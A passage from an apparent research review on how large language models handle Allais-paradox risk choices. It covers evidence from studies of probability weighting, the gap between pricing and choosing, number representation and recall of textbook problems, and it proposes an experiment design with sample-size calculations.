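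| 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | A or B |
| 10% chance of 7, or 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | C or D |

The first pair is the second choice in Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, with the prizes divided by 25. The experiment doesn't include the matching choice for any of its pairs, so it tests for neither common-ratio nor common-consequence violations.

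The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always does so. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and the order of the options strongly influenced their answers. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference.

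If reasoning models follow expected value, they should pass both Allais tests. Ge and colleagues fitted probability-weighting curves to the same answers using Tversky and Kahneman's formula, in which γ = 1 means no distortion. They also estimated the curvature of the value function for money. The fitted weighting curves conflict with the prediction that the models pass both tests. GPT-5.1 had a γ of 0.81 and the two Olmo-3 Think models had a γ of 1.16. Both fits were almost perfect.

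Yet both sets of parameters predict the same choices in all three pairs, as does expected value. The answers therefore cannot be used to distinguish between the curves, even though the curves make opposite predictions for Allais's problems. The next table applies the conditions for the two effects to each curve.

| γ | Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem | Allais's common-consequence problem |
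|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Standard (0.85 against 0.74) | Standard (0.027 against 0.011) |
| 1 | No effect | No effect |
| 1.16 | Reverse (0.76 against 0.82) | Reverse (0.006 against 0.009) |

Taken literally, the parameters for GPT-5.1 predict that it would choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. A model that follows expected value would take the riskier option both times. GPT-5.1 seems more likely to follow this simpler rule, since its answers fit a model that multiplies each payoff by its probability.

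Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into their exact parameter estimates. When they changed how the model handled losses, the estimate of γ for people fell from 0.79 to 0.13, with a similar quality of fit. A γ of 0.13 is so low that the curve falls over part of its range.

### Histories instead of stated chances

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models became much less likely to follow expected value and behaved somewhat more like people. The reasoning models from the leading companies changed less. Their fitted values of γ rose from about 0.8 to between 0.99 and 1.00, which predicts almost no effect in either test. This rise does not necessarily mean that the models treated chances differently. The estimate may be better with the payoff lists because it was based on 48 questions, compared with six for the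 stated probabilities.

Payoff histories would affect the two Allais tests differently. In Allais's common-consequence problem, B′ has a 1% chance of paying nothing. A list of 20 payoffs would omit that outcome 82% of the time (0.99^20), and every payoff listed for B′ would then be at least as high as A's. A model that relied on such a list would choose B′, which works against the standard effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, B has a 20% chance of paying nothing, and about 99% of 20-payoff lists would include that outcome. An experimenter using short histories could therefore find a common-ratio effect without a common-consequence effect just because rare outcomes were missing.

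### Distortions that may only be rules

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger distortion. It compares five models with 120 people on the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin, then guesses the colour of that box and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. Li and colleagues conclude that models overestimate the probability of likely events and underestimate that of unlikely ones more than people do.

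Their estimate comes from a formula for the chance of guessing red. Without its term for a bias towards one colour, the formula is

q^α / [q^α + (1−q)^α],

where q is the share of red boxes and α measures distortion. With six red boxes and α = 1, a player guesses red 60% of the time. With α = 10, the figure is 98%. The models nearly always guessed the more common colour, so the formula needs a high α to describe them.

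A correct guess wins the same amount whichever colour it is, so any player who prefers a better chance of winning should guess the more common colour every time. This holds whatever the shape of the player's weighting curve, so the guesses can't be used to estimate that shape. The bets could be informative, but the formula's result is also used as the player's perceived chance of winning, which makes a player who guesses almost perfectly seem overconfident. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, which is close to the strategy with the highest expected score.

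If the distortion were real, we would expect reverse effects in both tests. With α = 2, for example, both conditions fail at the canonical values, as they did for the curves fitted to the macaques. Always choosing the option with the highest expected score would produce no effect in either test.

A different problem arises in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which fits a weighting curve to choices between gambles and sure amounts. In that design, a 10% premium for certainty lowers the value of every gamble by the same proportion. An analyst could also describe the premium as a curve that is straight until it jumps at certainty, and this would give the same predictions for the three Allais choices. But Tversky and Kahneman's formula cannot produce a jump. Fitting it turns the premium into a bend in the curve, which wrongly predicts distortions in choices between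 two uncertain options.

In one task in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), neither option is certain. The model chooses between a lottery that pays $40 with probability 30% and $10 otherwise, and one that pays a larger prize with probability 10% and $5 otherwise. The larger prize rises from $68 to $1,700 across the choices, and a model that follows expected value switches to the second lottery once the prize reaches $150. The task shows how models treat small chances, but not how they treat an increase from a high probability to certainty, which matters for the common-consequence test. Prospect theory described some models well and others badly, and replacing the numerical probabilities with equivalent words changed both the choices and the fitted parameters.

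### Prices and choices disagree

Language models, like people, can choose a safer bet but put a higher price on a riskier one. In a preregistered experiment from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered 25,920 questions, each in a separate session. The main part used 28 pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a larger prize. The models chose between the two bets in one session and set a selling price for each bet in its own session.

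At the lowest reasoning settings, models' choices and prices favoured different bets 48.4% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because random answers would disagree half the time. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In 38.9% of cases a model chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and in 9.5% it did the opposite, so models favoured the safer bet about 29 percentage points more often in choices than in prices. At the highest reasoning settings the difference fell to about 20 points. Some of this difference could still come from answers being noisier in one task than in the other, as O'Donoghue and colleagues argue for people.

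Neither bet in these pairs was certain, so the pairs resemble the choice between C and D. A model that cautiously chooses C over D, and also chooses the sure payment A, passes both tests. If the same model prices D above C, and prices B and B′ below A, its prices show both standard effects. A test based on prices might therefore find Allais effects that a test based on choices would miss. Schneider and Shor found the reverse in people.

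But the disagreement cannot explain a gap between the two tests, because both use C and D. A gap would have to come from how the models price B and B′, which nobody has measured.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) compared the prices and choices of Google's Gemma-2-9B across the whole probability triangle. They asked the model to price lotteries over $0, $50 and $100, and to make 3,000 choices, each between the lottery it had just chosen and a new random one. The lotteries it kept most often gave a more detailed map of its preferences than its prices did, and the two maps looked quite different.

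The choice map could in principle test the independence axiom. If errors follow the logit model, points at the same height on the map are equally good, and expected utility requires the lines through them to be straight and parallel. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether they are. Their random lotteries gave every outcome a nonzero probability, so they never included a sure payment. Of the five Allais options, only B′ gives all three outcomes a nonzero probability.

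Zhu and colleagues used the maps to find a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with its preferences. Pushing the activity along that direction made the model take more risk, including in a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. They did not test the scaled-down version of that choice. An equal change in both choices would have suggested that the push altered how the model values money, whereas a change only in the choice with the sure payment would have suggested that it altered how the model treats certainty.

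### How models represent numbers

The way models represent numbers may be another source of Allais effects. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models' internal activity places numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, with large numbers closer together than small ones. Other researchers had found a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reconciles the results by pointing out that a logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a short range.

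If models compared probabilities on a logarithmic scale, they would show no common-ratio effect, because 20% and 25% are as far apart on that scale as 80% and 100%, which have the same ratio. They would still tend to violate independence in Allais's common-consequence problem, but in the reverse direction. The distance from 10% to 11% is more than nine times the distance from 99% to 100%, so a model would give little weight to the 1% risk in B′ and much more to C's higher chance of paying than D. It would therefore tend to choose B′ and then C.

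*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites evidence that models instead represent numbers digit by digit and partly confuse numerical distance with differences in spelling. If so, a model could represent 99 and 100 as further apart than 10 and 11, because 99 and 100 share no digits in the same position. That would reverse the prediction for the common-consequence test.

These studies concern numbers in general, and a model need not use such a scale when it chooses between lotteries. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained simple linear formulas to read the logarithm of a number from a model's internal activity, and reports that this activity contains information missing from the model's answers. The *psychophysics* experiments found a similar gap in behaviour. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated how they would feel about one amount of money at a time,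 their ratings were extremely compressed, and even small wins scored near the top of the scale. When they rated all the amounts together, their ratings were almost linear. A choice between lotteries also presents several amounts together, so a model with a compressed scale could still choose by expected value.

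## A test that would separate the explanations in language models

A connected problem yields three amounts: the high prizes at which a model switches from A to B, from A to B′, and from C to D. Each explanation of a model's choices predicts different changes in these amounts, so the three Allais measures can rule out many of the explanations. The table assumes that the model otherwise follows expected value.

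| Explanation | Common-ratio measure | Common-consequence measure | Mixture measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Expected utility plus sampling randomness | Zero, but choices show a false effect whose direction depends on H | Zero | Same as common ratio |
| Probability weighting (inverted S) | Positive | Positive | Either, depending on p and r |
| Premium for sure outcomes | Positive | Positive, 1/r times as large | Negative |
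| Treating close probabilities as equal | Positive | Positive, same size | Zero |
| Failing to cancel the shared outcome | Zero | Either | Equal and opposite to common consequence |
| Recall, in Kahneman and Tversky's problem | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Recall, in Allais's common-consequence problem | Zero | Positive | Negative |

### Which choice each explanation changes

With p = 0.80, r = 0.25 and a middle prize of 3,000, a model that calculates expected values correctly switches to the riskier option when the high prize passes 3,750 in all three choices. A curved utility function would move the switching point by the same amount in each choice.

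Sampling randomness doesn't move the switching points either. It creates false common-ratio and mixture effects in choices, but these reverse when the experimenter raises H past the switching point, whereas effects from a real preference would not.

Probability weighting changes all three amounts. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve and no other distortion, the minimum amounts at which the model takes each option are about 4,940 for B, 5,380 for B′ and 3,340 for D.

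A premium for certainty does not affect the choice between C and D, but it raises the other two amounts. Whatever the size of the premium, the common-consequence measure is 1/r times the common-ratio measure, so it is four times as large here and ten times as large at r = 0.1. Simplicity preferences are similar. If each additional outcome carries the same penalty, the ratio between the two measures is 2/r in units of utility.

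If the model instead treats 20% and 25% as equal, it takes D whenever H is above 3,000. Both tests include that choice, so both Allais measures are 750. The mistake should disappear when the chances are further apart, such as 50% and 25%, which result from p = 0.5 and r = 0.5.

A model that treats 20% and 25% as equal may also treat 95% and 100% as equal, since both gaps are five points. A always pays and B′ pays 95% of the time, so a model that does this will take B′ whenever H is above 3,000. The common-consequence measure then falls to zero and the mixture measure rises to 750. Sampling randomness can produce the same pattern in choices, but not in unbiased valuations.

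Failing to cancel the shared outcome affects only the choice between A and B′. A model can still get the right answer by adding up the whole of each lottery, so the failure matters only if the model then evaluates B′ incorrectly. A model that leaves out the 75% chance of 3,000 in B′ counts only the 20% chance of H, and chooses B′ only when H is above 15,000. A model that leaves out the 5% chance of nothing chooses B′ whenever H is above 3,000. The common-consequence measure is 11,250 in the first case and −750 in the second, while the common-ratio measure is zero in both.

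Recall is different because its predictions depend on which problem is famous. With the textbook prizes, a model that follows expected value takes the riskier option in every choice. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, recalling the famous answer would change the model's choice from B to A. The matching choice between A and B′ isn't famous, so the model would still take B′. In Allais's problem, recall would change B′ to A and leave the choice between A and B alone. Recall therefore predicts a common-ratio effect without a common-consequence effect at Kahneman and Tversky's values, and the opposite at Allais's.

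### Explanations that still look alike

Each connected problem gives only two independent numbers, because the common-ratio measure is the sum of the other two. If a model both favours certainty and confuses close probabilities, we cannot tell from one problem how much each tendency contributes. Even with many problems, some pairs of explanations are hard to separate.

- Treating close probabilities as equal has the same signs as Gul's disappointment theory and cautious expected utility. The best clue is whether the effect disappears once the chances in C and D are far enough apart.
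- A premium for certainty and a straight weighting curve that jumps at 100% make the same predictions for every p, r and prize. A change of presentation might separate them, if the premium depends on the words "for sure".
- A model that uses certainty only to break ties looks like one that calculates correctly, except when the expected values are exactly equal.
- A model may remember the lesson of the Allais paradox instead of the usual answer, and choose consistently because the textbook recommends it. At the canonical values it would look like a model that calculates.

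The list of explanations may also be incomplete. Zhu and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B's choices across the probability triangle with the predictions of expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, and neither theory matched the choices even roughly. A model might also imitate people's actual answers. At low p and r, it would then combine a common-ratio preference with a reverse common-consequence preference, which no single explanation in the table predicts.

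### Familiar problems and disguised ones

Researchers often take their questions from published research, as Bini and colleagues did for all sixteen of theirs, so recall is a real worry.

The most relevant evidence comes from probability puzzles. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were almost perfect on classic paradoxes, except Simpson's paradox. When the researchers disguised the same puzzles, performance fell by more than 20% on average.

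A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows more directly how recall can lead to a wrong answer. In the usual problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch. Avena and colleagues replaced the goats with sheep and made one of the sheep the prize the contestant wants. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. After the host reveals the ordinary sheep, the first door hides the valuable one with probability 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models still answered "switch". An arithmetic slip could also produce a wrong answer, but it would not favour the well-known answer to the usual problem.

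The disguises sometimes failed, and responses from some of the stronger models named the original puzzle. Changing only the prizes may therefore not hide an Allais problem, particularly if both choices appear together.

The St Petersburg paradox gives more ambiguous evidence. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The game's expected value is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for their highest offer. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 offers matched or came close to its expected value of $21. Removing the largest prizes should not make the game worth more, so many models were evidently not using the same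 rule for both versions.

Huang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned what a reasonable human answer looks like. But the prompt asked for a specific number of dollars, and the original game has no finite expected value. A model that would otherwise have calculated the expected value might have given a small number instead. Allais's problems avoid this difficulty because every option has a finite expected value.

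If a model's answers change when a problem is disguised, that is not enough to show that it was recalling the textbook version. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found strong fluctuations, even in reasoning models, when they varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. An experimenter therefore needs many disguised versions to see whether the answers to the textbook version fall outside the normal range of answers to the disguised ones.

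### The experiment, step by step

1. Choose the values of p and r. The 20 combinations that McGranaghan and colleagues used with people make a good grid. Adding Kahneman and Tversky's values and Allais's gives 22 connected problems.
2. Choose the prizes. At the canonical values, use the textbook prizes and also unfamiliar ones in the same ratio, such as 2,310 and 3,080 in place of 3,000 and 4,000. If recall causes the common-ratio effect, it should be much larger at r = 0.25 with the textbook prizes than at r = 0.2 or 0.3. The other explanations predict no such spike.
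3. Collect valuations. Hold the safer option fixed, raise the high prize in the riskier one, and find where the model switches. Do this at least twice for each pair of options, and use separate C-or-D answers for the two Allais measures.
4. Use the valuations to set the prizes for the choices. Include high prizes on both sides of each switching point, and a few exact ties to detect tie-breaking rules.
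5. Collect the choices, each in a new conversation so that the model cannot copy an earlier answer.
6. Vary the order of the options, their labels and the wording. Use each version for all three choices in a connected problem, so that a change of story cannot pass for an Allais effect.
7. Run everything with reasoning on and off, and at more than one temperature where the model allows it.

Step 3 can use the price list from *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), which had models compare a lottery with a series of sure amounts. The prompt also gave the lottery's expected value, which a new test should leave out because supplying it does the calculation for the model. A new test should also avoid telling models to maximise money, as Tak and colleagues did in their independence test. They found that thinking models maximise expected gains by default, so the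 instruction might hide what the other models do without it.

Step 4 matters because a badly chosen prize can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. McGranaghan and colleagues show this with their imaginary person, whose switching points are $36 for B, $34 for B′ and $30 for D. They suppose that errors are half as large in A-or-B as in C-or-D, and one and a half times as large in A-or-B′. This person's choices show all three effects in the right direction only if H is between $22 and $37. Above $42, for instance, the common-ratio effect reverses. The safest prize for a single test is midway between the two switching points it compares, so the valuations should come first.

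Equal errors in utility can bias average dollar valuations, so McGranaghan and colleagues also use a sign test, which checks whether positive and negative differences are equally common. If errors in utility are symmetric and differ between tasks only in scale, an expected-utility maximiser should produce each sign half the time, even if the average difference is not zero. An experimenter should report both the average difference and the sign test, and also compare valuations with choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* shows that valuations and choices can conflict.

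In the conversational models that Ge and colleagues found to be sensitive to the order of the options, balancing that order can make its effect look like sampling randomness. Suppose a model takes the first option unless the other is clearly better. It might choose correctly between A and B, where the gap is large, but follow the order in the other two choices, where the gap is small. After balancing, those two choices come out at 50% each, and setting the temperature to zero will not change this. The experimenter should therefore also report the results for each order separately.

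### Showing the shared outcome

One more change of presentation helps to separate the explanations that involve certainty and cancellation. In Allais's problem, the experimenter can write A as an 89% chance of 1 million and an 11% chance of 1 million. A still pays 1 million for sure, but its first line now matches the first line of B′:

| | Shared line | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89% chance of 1 million | 11% chance of 1 million |
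| B′ | 89% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing |

A model that crosses out the shared line is left with the choice between C and D. It should then answer both choices the same way, and the common-consequence effect should disappear. In the common-ratio test, the riskier option is B, a 10/11 chance of 5 million. B has no 89% chance of 1 million, so splitting A reveals nothing to cross out. If failure to cancel is the cause, splitting A should change the model's answers in the common-consequence test but not in the common-ratio test.

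Splitting A also removes the words "for sure". If a model favours options with that label, both effects should shrink. Cumulative prospect theory predicts no change in either test, because A's total chance of winning is still 100%. The experiment could therefore separate a rule about sure outcomes from a weighting curve that jumps at certainty, unless the model treats 89% and 11% as adding up to certainty. In that case, the rule also predicts no change.

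People sometimes change their answers just because a prize appears on two lines instead of one. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which analyses 686 people's risky choices, lists such splitting effects among the standard anomalies. The experiment therefore needs a control in which A has two lines that don't match B′, such as a 60% chance of 1 million and a 40% chance of 1 million. If splitting itself changes answers, the effect should appear in both versions, but if cancellation does, the effect should be stronger in the matching one.

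A study in people by Bruhin and colleagues is a partial precedent. Its one-die choices also put the common outcome in its own column, and the change mainly affected the common-consequence test.

### How many answers

Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two choices, with the usual 5% significance level. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares choosing the safer option and d is the difference between them, the number of answers for each choice is

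n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1−s₁) + s₂(1−s₂)] / d².

With shares of 55% and 45%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 answers per choice. Testing one model with one presentation and one reasoning setting therefore takes about 1,170 answers for the three choices in a connected problem, and about 25,740 for all 22 problems.

The same 390 answers per choice are enough to detect a 10-point gap between the two Allais effects, because the C-or-D share cancels out and leaves only the difference between the A-or-B and A-or-B′ shares. Testing whether splitting A changes one effect by 10 points more than the other requires comparing four shares, which takes about 780 answers per choice. Detecting a smaller effect of 6 points, the average size of the reverse common-consequence effect in McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, would take about 1,090 answers per choice.

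These calculations treat every answer as independent, which would be reasonable if 390 people had each answered once. But 390 answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt. At a temperature of zero they may all be identical, in which case the last 389 add no information. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from separate conversations can be independent draws from one model's output distribution without being like answers from different people. Lin (2025) calls the mistake of treating such answers as separate participants pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

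If the question is how a model answers Allais problems in general, the experimenter must sample different wordings. The cost of repeating the same wording depends on how similar its answers are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

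where n is here the number of answers per wording and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports a real case. It had 8,830 answers to 350 prompts and a correlation of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the answers were worth only about 1,716 independent ones.

With the same correlation, 39 wordings answered ten times each would have a design effect of 2.54, so the 390 answers would give as much information as about 154 independent answers. Matching 390 independent answers would take about 99 wordings, again with ten answers each. One answer to each of 390 wordings would be better still, though wordings that all follow one template are not fully independent either. The requirement may be lower if the experimenter uses the same wordings for all three choices and compares the choices within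 each wording. The effect of a wording that makes the model more cautious in all three choices would then largely cancel out.

A pilot study can replace some of this guesswork. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* repeatedly resampled its earlier data to see how precise its estimates would be with fewer runs or fewer trials. This method assumes that answers vary as much under the new prompts as under the old ones, an assumption the researchers did not test.

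Conclusions about models in general require testing many models as well as many wordings. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Reporting results for each model separately is safer.

### Comparing models with people

Models receive no money, so the fairest human comparison is with people choosing between hypothetical prizes of the same size. Wu's net common-ratio effect of 33 points and Huck and Müller's net common-consequence effect of 18 points are reasonable benchmarks for the two textbook problems. But the two effects were measured in different people and formats, so an experimenter should not compare their sizes.

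McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment covers the right grid, but it used real prizes. It would be better to give people the same questions as the models, with the same hypothetical prizes, as Ge and colleagues did for their three pairs of lotteries. Lin adds that an experimenter must check that the questions measure the same thing in people and models before comparing their average scores.

The experimenter should compare net effects, not violation rates. Suppose a model chooses A in 60% of one set of conversations and C in 40% of a separate set, a net effect of 20 points. If the experimenter pairs the answers at random, 36% of the pairs are standard violations and 16% are reverse ones, a total of 52%. But no single respondent gave both answers in a pair, so this rate is not comparable with the share of people who contradict themselves.

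### Would training against one violation remove the other?

Experimenters who can retrain a model have another way to learn whether the two violations share a cause. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes penalising a model during training when its answers break the axioms of rational choice. People don't have to supply correct answers, because a computer can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. One penalty is the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the model's stated probabilities. The others apply to how the model divides a budget among goods, or among investments that pay in different states of the world.

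Each penalty is designed to be zero exactly when some set of beliefs, some utility function, or both could explain the answers. But this covers only the answers the experimenter collected, and none of the three tests uses Allais pairs. A model can divide budgets consistently and still weight probabilities. The investment test comes closer to testing expected utility, but it allows any beliefs. A model that treated a stated 80% chance as 61% throughout that test could pass it, then fail a common-ratio test that compares 80% with other chances.

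Penalizing common-ratio violations in training would not necessarily remove common-consequence violations. A model that chooses A over B, A over B′, and D over C fails both tests. If training makes it choose C over D, both violations disappear. If training instead makes it choose B over A, only the common-ratio violation disappears, because the model still chooses A over B′ and D over C. Similarly, a penalty on common-consequence violations could leave the common-ratio violation, because the model could start choosing B′ over A and still choose A over B and D over C.

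Training a model to pass the common-ratio test at every value of p and r would narrow the possibilities but would not guarantee that it passes the common-consequence test. If the model weights probabilities along a continuous curve w, passing every common-ratio test requires w(pr) = w(p)·w(r), which only curves of the form w(q) = q^a satisfy. All of these curves except the straight line still violate the common-consequence test. To guarantee that both violations disappear, the training must penalise both, or penalise one together with the mixture effect.

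Training a model on one test may still reduce its violations on the other. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent with one another, although the training did not target consistency. If a penalty on common-ratio violations teaches a model to calculate expected values, it should remove both effects. If the model learns only to give matching answers when all the chances shrink by the same factor, the common-consequence effect could remain. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by training on common-ratio pairs alone, then testing common-consequence pairs with new prizes, wordings and values of p and r.

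The test would have to include several high prizes, because a model can avoid every violation by always taking the safer option. Andrews warns that consistent answers can still serve terrible goals, and proposes the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. He would also count different answers to two descriptions of the same problem as a violation. That makes sense for training, but an experimenter looking for the cause of an Allais effect should record such failures separately, since they may be unrelated to the independence axiom.
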